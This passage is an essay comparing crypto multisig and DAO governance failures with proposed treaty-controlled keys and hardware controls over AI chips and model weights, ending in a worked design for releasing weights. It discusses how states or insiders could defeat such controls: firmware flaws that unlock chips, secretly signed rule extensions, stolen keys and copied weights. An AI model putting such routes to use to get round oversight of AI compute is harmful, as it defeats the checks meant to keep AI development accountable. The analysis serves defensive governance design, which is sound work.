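A halt can still be the quickest way to limit the damage. In August 2026, an attacker drained more than 148 million tokens from wallets on KiiChain, using the same technique 18 times until the chain stopped. CryptoPotato's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains to Halt* reports KiiChain's complaint that the shared software's developers had published a fix for one of the flaws three days earlier without advising networks to halt. KiiChain argued that a halt would have contained the danger much faster than an upgrade, which validators must first review,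 test and install.

Halting a system also gives its defenders more leverage in a negotiation. The operators of Liquid Network, which is linked to Bitcoin, stopped it in September 2026 after an unauthorised withdrawal of almost 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million. The people responsible claimed to be well-meaning security researchers, and according to White, they returned 3,400 bitcoin after some discussion. They kept 600, worth about $48 million, a much better deal than Indexed Finance's attacker got.

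### The fork Ethereum made and the one it refused

A halt alone does not change the ledger. To return stolen money, operators have to adopt software that changes a balance without its holder's signature. Cosmos Hub's validators did this on a small scale when they moved the attacker's ATOM. Ethereum's operators did it in 2016, when they adopted the fork that took the stolen ether from The DAO's attacker.

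In that fork, each operator chose which software to run, and each user and exchange chose which version of the ledger to treat as the real one. No contract or council had the authority to decide for them. Most accepted the transfer. Those who refused kept the old history, and their network still exists as Ethereum Classic, though Travers Smith notes that it has never had the same following. People who owned ether before the split had a balance on both networks afterwards. A fork therefore allows dissenters to keep their own version of the ledger, which they can't do after a veto or a council's action. But it also divides the network, and Pahari and colleagues warn that a split can reduce a blockchain's value and security.

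The owners of Parity's frozen wallets never got a similar rescue. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference, because in dollars they lost access to roughly three times as much as The DAO had lost, although only a seventh as much ether.

Several other differences may have mattered. The DAO's users had about a month to stop a thief from getting the money, whereas nobody stood to gain from Parity's frozen ether and no deadline forced a decision. Parity had also put off acting on a warning, so a rescue would have spared the company the consequences of its own mistake. Its proposed remedy, allowing new code at a destroyed contract's address, would have weakened a guarantee for every Ethereum user. Tornado Cash's attacker later profited from this kind of replacement.

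These explanations came after the event, and nobody had said beforehand what would justify a fork. The owners of the frozen wallets had as good a claim to their money as The DAO's members had to theirs, but no rule entitled them to the same treatment.

### Does an override protect the members or rule them?

Supporters of overrides can point to how slow votes are. Under Arbitrum's normal procedure, Kelp's attackers would have had more than a month to move the ether. Robby Greenfield, commenting on the council's notice, contrasted the freeze with Aave's response to the same crisis. Aave had around $8 billion exposed, and its voters couldn't change the risk settings quickly enough. These examples, along with the token attacks that Pahari and colleagues reviewed, make a good case that a system holding large sums needs somebody who can intervene before the next vote.

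The same commenter worried about how far the council's power extends, because the function it used to freeze a thief's money could have moved anyone's. Another participant pointed out that the council had no published criteria for using its emergency powers and no formal rule about who could request their use. Several people asked for a written policy that would also require a full report after each intervention. Travers Smith warns that if investigators trace stolen money to the wrong address, a council may take an innocent person's savings without a hearing.

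One commenter considered the freeze a sensible compromise, because the council only held the money and left its release to a vote. But the council showed this restraint partly by choice, since nine members can replace the Inbox contract and could have sent the ether to any address. The DAO's control over the frozen funds therefore also depends on the council continuing to respect it.

Critics say such cases prove that people have always held the final authority and that "code is law" was only a slogan. The record largely supports them. Even without a formal override, operators can still change the software they run. Ethereum has no council and no binding vote on its rules. Its users and developers debate changes until there seems to be enough support, and Pahari and colleagues cite research showing that a small group writes and implements most changes.

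Even so, the number of people who must agree matters a great deal. On Arbitrum, nine people can move someone's money in an afternoon. On Ethereum, thousands of operators and users would have to accept the change, and they turned down Parity's customers even though hardly anyone disputed who owned the ether. Travers Smith makes a similar point about Bitcoin, where such a change is technically possible but has severe social drawbacks. A project can decide how many people must agree only for its own contracts. When Seamless's members voted to give up all control over their protocol, they removed the project's own override, but whoever can change the network it runs on kept that power.

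## How far does the comparison with treaty-controlled AI keys hold?

Nine members of Arbitrum's council can take money from a thief because the contracts they control already run on a working network. Nobody has built anything comparable for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale. It puts joint cryptographic control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative", and notes that "No prototype exists". The comparison is therefore between 15 years of experience with wallets and votes and a handful of proposals for AI.

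### What people have proposed

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described a "start switch" for very large computations that several parties would share. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it, giving the parties digital "votes" and "vetoes". Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme risks might justify it. The switch would stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but it would give each veto holder enormous power over technical progress.

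Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that AI hardware should need regular signatures from several international bodies, so the signers would have to keep renewing their consent.

The most detailed proposal comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three linked reports. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data and instructions going in or out. This second processor could encrypt whatever left the chip, certify facts about a computation without revealing its details and, optionally, refuse jobs that broke a set of rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase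 its secrets and could also destroy the chip.

A treaty can limit AI training without shared keys. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would create an international agency with a 15-member council. States would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in declared facilities, and the agency could order them to pause a training run. The articles that set up the agency and limit training don't provide for a shared key. Governments would carry out the agency's orders, much as multisig signers carry out a Snapshot vote, and a state that ignored an order would still have working chips.

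*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of software enforcement, in which a state's AI agents would obey its instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. Other states would not have to approve each action, but enforcement would depend on how the agents interpreted the treaty.

Some of the components already exist. According to Ansari, the factory fuses secret keys into each Nvidia H100 chip, which checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature and can prove to a remote party what it is running. Nvidia sells this as protection for customers' data. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protection didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in governance functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years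 to spread widely enough to matter.

These proposals draw little on how multisig wallets and DAOs have performed. Sastry and colleagues mention multisignature protocols as a possible building block, but the precedent they cite is the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person to open. Ansari likewise compares joint control with the two-person rule for nuclear launches. Neither passage covers how multisigs or DAOs have failed. Most of the parallels with those failures are therefore inferences, and nobody has tested them on AI hardware.

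### Decrypting weights, licensing chips and changing rules

A shared AI key could do three quite different jobs, and a wrong approval has different consequences in each.

A treaty-controlled key could decrypt an AI model's weights. Each state would hold a share of the key, and a computer would decrypt the weights once enough states contributed their shares. If the decrypted weights leaked from that computer, whoever obtained them could run the model from then on without the states' approval.

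A treaty body could license hardware for a limited period. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. In another design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks with use, and they stop the chip if nobody renews it. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

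Or it could sign a firmware update that changes the rules for what every chip can run. This is the closest to what DAOs do when they amend a governance contract.

| What the key does | If the signers wrongly approve | If the signers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypts weights | Someone may copy the model, and the copy doesn't expire | Nobody can decrypt the file, but earlier copies still work |
| Licenses hardware | The chips run until the licence ends, and their output remains | The chips slow down or stop |
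| Changes the rules | Every updated chip follows the bad rule until the signers replace it | The old rule stays in force or expires |

When a wallet's signers refuse to act, the money usually stays where it is, whereas a refusal by the signers of a licence stops data centres, including any that hospitals or banks depend on. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for anyone to have such leverage over them.

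Requiring fewer signatures can reduce one state's power to switch off other states' chips, but it makes a stolen key more useful to a thief. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. With five such states, a chip would stop only if all five refused to license it, but a thief would need only one key to license chips for anybody. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will be. Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates that risk, but it lets any one state switch off everyone's chips.

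In a signature scheme, a missing signature also has the same effect as a refusal, whether the government objects, is still deliberating or has lost its key. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of joint control. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, medium-sized training runs count as approved if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline.

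### Who may change the rules on the chips

*International Security Applications* describes a basic arrangement in which a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign every rule change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks down, so that nobody can keep using an old one.

Expiry would let any approver threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by withholding its signature. The report therefore lets a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version, but requires unanimity to change the rules. Among existing multisigs, Stellar's comes closest, with separate thresholds for payments and for changes of signers. A later generation of chips might instead fall back on permanent rules that allow only small computations, though the report expects this to be very hard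 to build at first.

The alternative is a vote in which a change needs k of n votes and some states may have more votes than others. According to the report, major states are likely to insist on enough votes to block a change, which it gives as n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1. In the five-state laboratory, which has ten votes and a threshold of seven, State A can't block a change with its three votes because the other states have the seven needed to pass it.

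The approvers could also cheat by signing conflicting rules. Suppose they all agree on a stricter rule, and then a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres. Chips that receive only the extension cannot detect the new rule. A Safe wallet prevents this with its nonce, a single counter that the network keeps and everyone can see. AI chips have no such shared record, and each acts on the files its owner supplies.

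*International Security Applications* offers several partial remedies. Requiring a majority for extensions makes secret extensions harder, but with only three approvers, any two can still collude against the third. Chips could prove which version they were running, but a state could claim that some had been lost in transit and install them in a secret data centre. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a sealed device that numbered everything it signed and refused to sign conflicting versions, though the report leaves the details to further research.

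The blockchain behind a multisig wallet checks signatures, establishes which approvals came first, and shows everyone the same result. A treaty that required multiple signatures but had no shared record would lose the last two protections.

### Weights can be copied

Stolen ether is useful to a thief only while the network's operators accept the thief's balance, so they can freeze it or undo the theft with a fork. Decrypted weights are an ordinary file that works on any suitable computer, so operators cannot disable or remove the copies with a fork.

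A theft of weights may also be harder to notice. The Ronin theft was discovered because money was missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owners may never notice. Investigators could follow the money stolen from Ronin and Bybit on a public ledger, but no such ledger exists for files.

Hardware controls are only a partial backstop. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. If its weights became public, someone with moderate expertise could use the model without training it, which is the stage hardware controls can best restrict. They see no obvious parallel with nuclear weapons, where knowing how to design one has often not been enough to build it.

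Several designs would avoid handing anyone a usable file. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt weights before sending them out, so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. A state could then use another state's model without being able to copy or alter it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two other approaches. Developers could split a model so that each party held some of its parameters, or run it in encrypted form so that reading the results required every party's key. Both would make the parties' consent necessary for each use, as in a wallet. But a party that obtained the others' pieces of a split model would have the whole model permanently.

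Licences resemble a wallet's approvals more closely, because their effect ends. If the signers are deceived into granting a one-week licence, the recipient gets a week of computing, although a model trained during that week outlasts the licence.

### Chips in the hands of those they restrain

If one operator of a blockchain alters the ledger, the others ignore the change. But an AI chip may sit in a data centre that belongs to the government it is meant to restrain, and that government has laboratories and as much time as it needs to try to tamper with the chip.

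The second of the linked reports, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), reviews the available protection. Only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older device from IBM, one of the two manufacturers. The report still concludes that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are also harder to seal than most cryptographic equipment because some give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure.

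The cost per device matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips. A state that had to open each chip in a laboratory might unlock only a few, but a flaw in the firmware could let it unlock all of them at once, just as a single altered website produced three signatures at Bybit. *International Security Applications* describes how a state could exploit such a flaw to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign any change of rules, so that the restrictions would still bind every other state.

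Ansari argues that governance hardware could be breakable as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find, as with the seals on nuclear material. This is more realistic than requiring unbreakable hardware, but it depends on inspectors having access and governments responding to what they find, whereas a multisig wallet can reject a forged signature without inspectors or governments.

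The manufacturer also has to be trustworthy. A factory that fuses secret keys into chips could keep copies or build in a flaw for one government's use. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that all the relevant parties monitor production. A state that can make advanced chips could still leave the arrangement gradually by making unrestricted ones. The others would have some warning, because new chips take years to design and manufacture.

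Even an uncompromised chip can check only what it can measure. It could count the operations in a training run, but Petrie and colleagues note that it couldn't determine whether someone using a model to search for software flaws meant to repair or exploit them. States could agree on limits to computing power much more easily than on a technical definition of misuse.

### Votes that aren't for sale on an exchange

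Of the ways attackers have captured DAOs, the open purchase of votes applies least to a treaty. A treaty lists its voters and fixes how many votes each has, so nobody could borrow a majority for one transaction, as at Beanstalk, or build one up through 29 anonymous addresses, as at Compound. Low turnout should also be less of a danger, because a few governments with diplomats in the room are easier to assemble than thousands of token holders.

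Governments can still pay for influence. Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) found that US aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it took one of the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when votes should be worth more. This fits the idea that donors pay for votes, but it doesn't show that the aid changed any particular vote.

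The draft AI treaty would create similar incentives. Its council has five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for states elected to two-year terms. Each member has one vote and no veto. If the agency's staff proposed a higher limit on training runs, the council could approve it by a majority of those present and voting. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough. A state that wanted the higher limit would know which governments to approach.

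Under a unanimity rule, a rich state cannot win by buying a majority, but every approver can demand something in return for not blocking a decision. *International Security Applications* warns that approvers could use the threat of a shutdown to extract excessive concessions. Unlike a small token holder, an approver with a veto knows that its signature is decisive and can demand more for it. It could also secretly sell the use of its key, as a DAO voter could.

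### Two governments, one key

A signature shows that someone has a state's key, but not that they represent the state. After a coup or during a civil war, two governments may both claim a country's vote. Diplomats can postpone choosing between them or leave the seat empty. A chip would accept a signature from anyone who had the key, including an ousted minister who had taken it abroad.

Replacing the disputed key might be impossible. If every approver must sign each change of rules, and the list of approvers' keys is part of those rules, then the holder of the disputed key has to approve its removal. DAOs have the same problem if a veto holder can veto their own dismissal. As long as a majority kept extending the current rules, the chips would keep working, but nobody could change what they allowed.

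If a majority could replace a member's key, the other members would in effect be choosing which government to recognise. They might split along existing alliances, and a large bloc could use a doubtful claim to take away a rival's vote. Arbitrum's council had a milder version of this problem when two groups of victims claimed Kelp DAO's ether. Ansari lists how to manage keys and how to select signatories among the questions that designers of joint control have yet to answer.

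### When the attacker is a member

States are among the most successful attackers of multisigs, but the North Korean hackers blamed for the Bybit theft were outsiders. A treaty's signers would include states that have strong intelligence services, hold a valid key and own many of the chips.

A member that already holds one key is much more likely than an outsider to obtain enough keys to control the wallet. In a 3-of-5 wallet where each key has a 5 per cent risk of theft, an outsider has a 0.12 per cent chance of obtaining three. A member needs only two of the other four, so its chance is about 1.4 per cent, or 12 times as high. A state can also use its courts or, as the arrest of Multichain's chief executive showed, its police. A government could order a company on its territory to alter the software that other members use for signing.

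A member would also have different motives from a thief, who compares the value of a treasury with the cost of taking it. *International Security Applications* models the choice for two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth W. Let d be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating then pays if

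W(1 − d)p > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state gains by cheating only if p is above about 74 per cent. According to the report, such an advantage is unlikely if the others can detect cheating quickly. But suppose a state finds a flaw that frees its own chips while its rival's remain restricted, raising p to 90 per cent. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and the state would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 26 per cent.

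For this reason, the report tentatively favours chips that prove how they have been used over chips that enforce the rules. A state that discovers its rival cheating can respond at once if its own chips only report on their use, but if they enforce the rules, it must first get around its own restrictions. The model's numbers are illustrative, and the report acknowledges that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. Allowing for that would make cheating more attractive in some cases, because a failed attempt would do the cheater less harm than the model assumes.

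## What would these failures change in the design of treaty-controlled AI keys?

Suppose the five-state laboratory wants to send a copy of its model's weights to a new data centre in State C. A sealed release device holds the encrypted weights and will re-encrypt them for the new centre's chips once enough members have signed. States A and B still have a signing weight of 3 each, C has 2, and D and E have 1 each. An ordinary computation needs a total of 7, but a release needs stricter rules because nobody can recall leaked weights.

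The table lists rules for the release and the evidence for each. "Repeated incidents" means that at least two recorded failures support the rule, and "argument" means that no recorded failure directly supports it. The time limits are illustrations.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Members, weights and thresholds stay fixed during a vote | Repeated incidents: Term Labs, Audius, Abracadabra |
| The signed text identifies the file, the destination and the code that will run | Repeated incidents: Tornado Cash, Term Labs, Bybit |
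| Approvals lapse unless enough arrive within three days | One incident: Drift |
| Each member reads the text on equipment from its own supplier | Repeated incidents: Radiant, Bybit, WazirX |
| Four of the five members must approve a release | Argument |
| An approved release waits 14 days | Repeated incidents: Beanstalk, Drift |
| The connection out of the laboratory is too slow for a quick theft | Argument |
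| Changes to members, weights and code have their own procedure | Repeated incidents: Bybit, Term Labs, Audius |
| Each member backs up its own key and proves every year that it works | One incident: Multichain |
| The others can suspend a member that misses two yearly tests | Argument |
| Separate duty officers can pause a release for a week | Repeated incidents: Kelp DAO, Binance, Neutron |
| The officers must report every pause | Argument, prompted by criticism of the Kelp DAO freeze |

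Several of these rules already operate outside cryptocurrency, in the protection of the internet's directory of names and in AI companies' own security.

### The key to the internet's root zone

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, carries signatures so that software can detect forged entries. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet naming coordinator ICANN, holds the topmost key. PTI uses it to sign a second key, which belongs to the company Verisign, and Verisign uses that key to sign the root zone. No one may take part in controlling both keys.

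PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use the topmost key. An administrator and a witness enter the room together, and two controllers open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then unlock the deposit boxes that contain what is needed to activate the signing device. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the seven officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

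If 5 per cent of these trusted people are dishonest, PTI puts the chance of finding a group able to collude at less than one in a million. If they are dishonest independently of one another, the chance rises from about one in 11 million with one administrator and one witness to about one in 550,000 with five of each. The calculation does not cover honest people who are deceived, as the signers at Radiant and Bybit were.

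PTI's ceremonies offer some protection against deception because they are public and follow a script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the official record of the session on 12 August 2026, includes the script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system with its hash. Anyone can compare what the participants did with what they had planned. The key is also used for only one purpose, so an unusual request would stand out.

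A treaty body could copy most of this for releasing model weights, though states might want to keep the footage among themselves. The process would be too slow for approving computations every day. The August session signed Verisign's key for a whole quarter, and PTI is only required to be able to arrange a ceremony with 30 days' notice.

### Two people for access to AI weights

AI companies need faster approvals. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to remove standing high-privilege access to its model weights. Under the resulting system, described in a report Anthropic published in May 2025, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July,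 Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. OpenAI's framework also calls for several people to approve sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

The second approval makes a single stolen account less useful, but how much less depends on how many employees can give it. Suppose a thief has an independent 1 per cent chance of compromising each eligible employee's account. The chance of compromising at least two accounts is about 0.1 per cent with five eligible employees and 3.6 per cent with 30.

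Anthropic's security standard also doesn't cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That includes the people who request access under the two-person rule. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends stronger industry-wide controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. But it says developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. A treaty laboratory can't assume that, because a member is better placed than any outsider to steal the weights.

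### Fixing the rules before the vote

State C submits its proposal on 1 March. The laboratory keeps a register of the members, their keys and weights, the thresholds and the hash of the release device's code. The proposal is tied to the current version of the register, and any change to the register has to wait until the release has gone ahead or lapsed. Otherwise the members could do what Abracadabra's voters did and pass a proposal under a quorum set by the proposal itself. The members also have to compare their copies of the register regularly, in case whoever maintains it shows them different versions.

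Freezing the register completely during a vote would be dangerous, because if a thief stole D's key on 2 March, the laboratory would have to keep counting signatures made with it. The register should therefore still allow one change, suspending a key. A suspension can remove an approval but can't add one or lower the threshold. D could suspend its own key without asking anyone. The thief could suspend it too, but would gain nothing.

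### Signing one described action

The text that members sign contains the hash of the weights file, the identity keys of the chips that will receive it, the hash of the transfer program, the version of the register, a serial number and an expiry date. The readable description comes from these fields, so C can't attach a misleading one, as the attackers did at Beanstalk and Term Labs. Including the program's hash prevents a substitution like the one at Tornado Cash. The device also has no general command like a Safe's delegatecall.

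The text can identify the chips, but it can't prove that they are in the new data centre or that the centre is secure. Inspectors from at least two members would have to visit, read the identity keys from the hardware and check who could access the weights. Anthropic similarly requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including approval of access.

If fewer than four members sign by 4 March, the approvals already given lapse. A signer can also withdraw its approval before the release without the others' agreement, which Drift's council members could not do. The root zone uses longer limits. Under PTI's policy, a signature can be valid for at most 21 days and can't expire more than 180 days ahead.

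But people sometimes have good reasons to sign in advance. In October 2026, PTI was due to replace the root zone's topmost key. IANA's logs from the August ceremony list one set of signatures for going ahead, one for extending the existing phase and two for backing out. If something had gone wrong in October, PTI would presumably not have needed to reassemble the officers. However, such signatures are stored approvals, like the ones Drift's attackers exploited.

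The laboratory could allow its members to store approvals for orders that restrict access, such as cutting off the new centre, but not for orders that grant it. Someone who stole these approvals could then cause an outage but couldn't use them to obtain the weights. There is little experience to show whether states would accept even that risk.

### Reading the text on separate equipment

Each member reads the text on its own equipment before signing. Giving every signer a different tool greatly reduced the risk of theft in the earlier calculation, which assumed an outside attacker.

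Suppose instead that A is the attacker and supplied D and E's signing equipment. A can sign for itself and trick D and E into approving, so it needs only one more approval, from B or C. If A has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each of B's and C's keys and a 2 per cent chance of compromising each of their signing tools, it has about a 13 per cent chance of getting that approval. If D and E had independent equipment with the same risks, A would need three approvals from the other four members, and its chance would be about 0.12 per cent. A small state that accepts cheap equipment from a powerful ally can therefore endanger everyone else. The treaty should give every member the right to know who supplies the others and to object to a supplier.

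The drawback of separate programs is that they will sometimes interpret the same text differently. If one program wrongly rejects a date, the other four members can still approve the release, but two such errors would block it. A single shared program would avoid these disagreements and let all five states concentrate their reviewers on it, but a bug like Tally's could then mislead all of them at once.

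The release device could run a single small program that every member reviews, while separate programs display the text. Members could test their displays on a shared set of examples and refuse to sign until they had explained any disagreement between them. PTI's practice has elements of both approaches. Its signing computer uses a published operating system, and since March 2024 its policy has covered signing devices from two manufacturers.

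### Four members and a two-week wait

Every group of four members has a combined weight of at least 7, so the weights don't affect releases under the four-member rule. Any two members can block a release, but no member can veto one alone. Based on the earlier figures for stolen and lost keys, this rule makes both theft and lock-out less likely than requiring a weight of 8 would. A and B may still insist on the higher weight, because it would give each of them a veto.

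These failures support a delay between approval and execution more strongly than a higher threshold. At Beanstalk and Drift, the attackers used their approvals before anyone could react. The record doesn't show that a higher threshold would have prevented thefts, and Chainflip's threshold of 100 did not prevent one.

Suppose A, B, C and D sign by 4 March. The release then waits until 18 March, and all four approvals must still stand on that date. If D discovers that its screen showed the wrong destination, it can withdraw its approval, leaving only three. D and E could already have blocked the release by not signing, so this gives them no new power. Keeping the original approvals also avoids a second round of signatures, which would give absent members another chance to hold up the release.

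C should also be able to withdraw its own proposal, for example if it finds a mistake in the list of chips. The proposer has this right in nine of the DAOs with binding votes that Pahari and colleagues studied. They note that somebody else can then correct and resubmit the proposal, but also that a proposer who cancels arbitrarily wastes everyone's time and money.

The two-week wait would be harmful if it also applied to urgent repairs, because it could leave a known flaw in the release device open to attack. Decisions that restrict access could therefore take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless the members confirmed them, while decisions that grant access would always wait. The distinction isn't perfect, because cutting off a data centre that hospitals depend on could do more harm than leaving it connected for another day.

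An attacker can remove a delay that exists only in software by changing the software, as happened at Term Labs. Anthropic has begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that copying these large files would take a thief a long time. It calls these controls preliminary and doesn't give a rate. At 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to send. A vote couldn't remove a limit that was built into the cable or its hardware.

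The limit would also slow the approved release, so the laboratory might have to send encrypted drives by courier. PTI moves copies of its key in sealed, tamper-evident bags carried by staff with trusted roles. If it loses track of a bag on the way, PTI must treat the key inside as compromised and never use it. If a drive went missing, the laboratory could likewise cancel the release and re-encrypt the weights for a new set of drives.

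### Changing the members or the code

The release can't include an instruction to add a member, change a weight or replace the device's code. Those changes need approval from four members, a month's notice and separate keys that each state keeps offline. For a code change, members must also receive the full source at the start of that month. A month would have been long enough for the warning about Parity's library to arrive, though somebody would still have had to act on it.

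Rival states would want to agree in advance on what counts as a minor change to the treaty's rules. PTI and Anthropic are poor models for this because each is a single organisation that can decide for itself. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the rules for the root key, and it alone decides which amendments are important enough to need notice. It can also make urgent security amendments that take effect on publication. In May 2025, the same month as its report on the new protections, Anthropic made what it described as a minor change to its policy. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders.

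Replacing keys can also take much longer than approving the replacement. The latest change of the root zone's topmost key is only the second since signing began in 2010 (Arends, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, 2026). PTI began publishing the new key in January 2025 so that software around the world could learn to recognise it. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the new key took over on 11 October 2026 and that ICANN considered the change complete but was assessing reports of affected systems. The old key will remain valid until January 2027.

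A long overlap between the old and new keys prevents outages, but it also gives anyone who has stolen the old key more time to use it. The laboratory could update one release device in a day, but if thousands of chips elsewhere check the same keys, it should rehearse the key replacement before it needs one.

### Lost keys and absent members

A state can protect itself against losing its key without giving the other members any control over it. It could divide the key into five shares, store them at separate national institutions and require any three to rebuild it. If each share independently has a 5 per cent chance of being lost and a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing the key falls from 5 to 0.12 per cent, as does the chance of its theft. If all five members did this, the risk of lock-out with a threshold of 8 would fall from 10 to about 0.23 per cent. Lost keys would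 then be much less likely to stop the laboratory, though A and B could still use their vetoes deliberately.

The institutions must be independent of one another, because a single coup or arrest could otherwise give somebody all five shares. Storage matters too. Ray and Saraswathi point out that a copy on a fire-resistant titanium plate is harder for the owner to lose without being easier to steal. Keeping keys off-site protects them from theft but can put them out of the owner's reach.

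PTI similarly separates recovery from daily use. Three of the seven officers can activate the key, but rebuilding the key that protects its backups takes five of seven shares, which outside holders keep. PTI requires every holder to prove each year that they still have their share, and it has written procedures for losing more than four. The laboratory could ask each member to sign a harmless test message every year to discover a missing key before an important vote.

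A backup doesn't help if a member stops taking part or two governments claim its seat. If a member missed two tests, the other four could suspend it. A release would still need four approvals, so all the remaining members would have to agree, and suspending a rival wouldn't make a release easier.

Ordinary computations are a harder case because, if the others suspend A, they have exactly the weight of 7 that a computation needs, and any one absence would stop the laboratory. Lowering the threshold to 5 would keep it running but would let B and C approve computations alone, which would give them a reason to make A miss its tests. The treaty could limit the lower threshold to work already under way, which would protect existing services without letting B and C start new projects alone.

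### A pause with limits

Each member appoints a duty officer, whose key is different from the one used to approve releases. PTI likewise allows each trusted person only one role. Any two of the five officers can pause the release once, for a week, and can also suspend the new centre's access for a week. They can't send weights anywhere, alter the register or extend their own powers.

The threshold of two makes the officers more likely to act in time. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable at a given moment, the chance that fewer than two are available is about 0.7 per cent. The risk of being unable to act rises to 5.8 per cent with a threshold of three and 26 per cent with a threshold of four. The low threshold also makes mistaken or malicious pauses easier. That is tolerable for a new release, which any two members could have blocked anyway, but suspending a data centre already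 in use is more serious, so its operator should be able to appeal to the members during the week.

The officers must tell every member within a day what they stopped and why, and give them a full report within two weeks. Participants in Arbitrum's forum wanted similar rules after its council froze the ether from the Kelp DAO theft. If the officers had found a flaw that still needed repair, publishing the details immediately could help attackers. Cosmos Hub's developers kept the details of a flaw secret for this reason. The public version of the report could therefore wait until the flaw was repaired, but the laboratory would have to publish it by a fixed date even if the repair wasn't finished.
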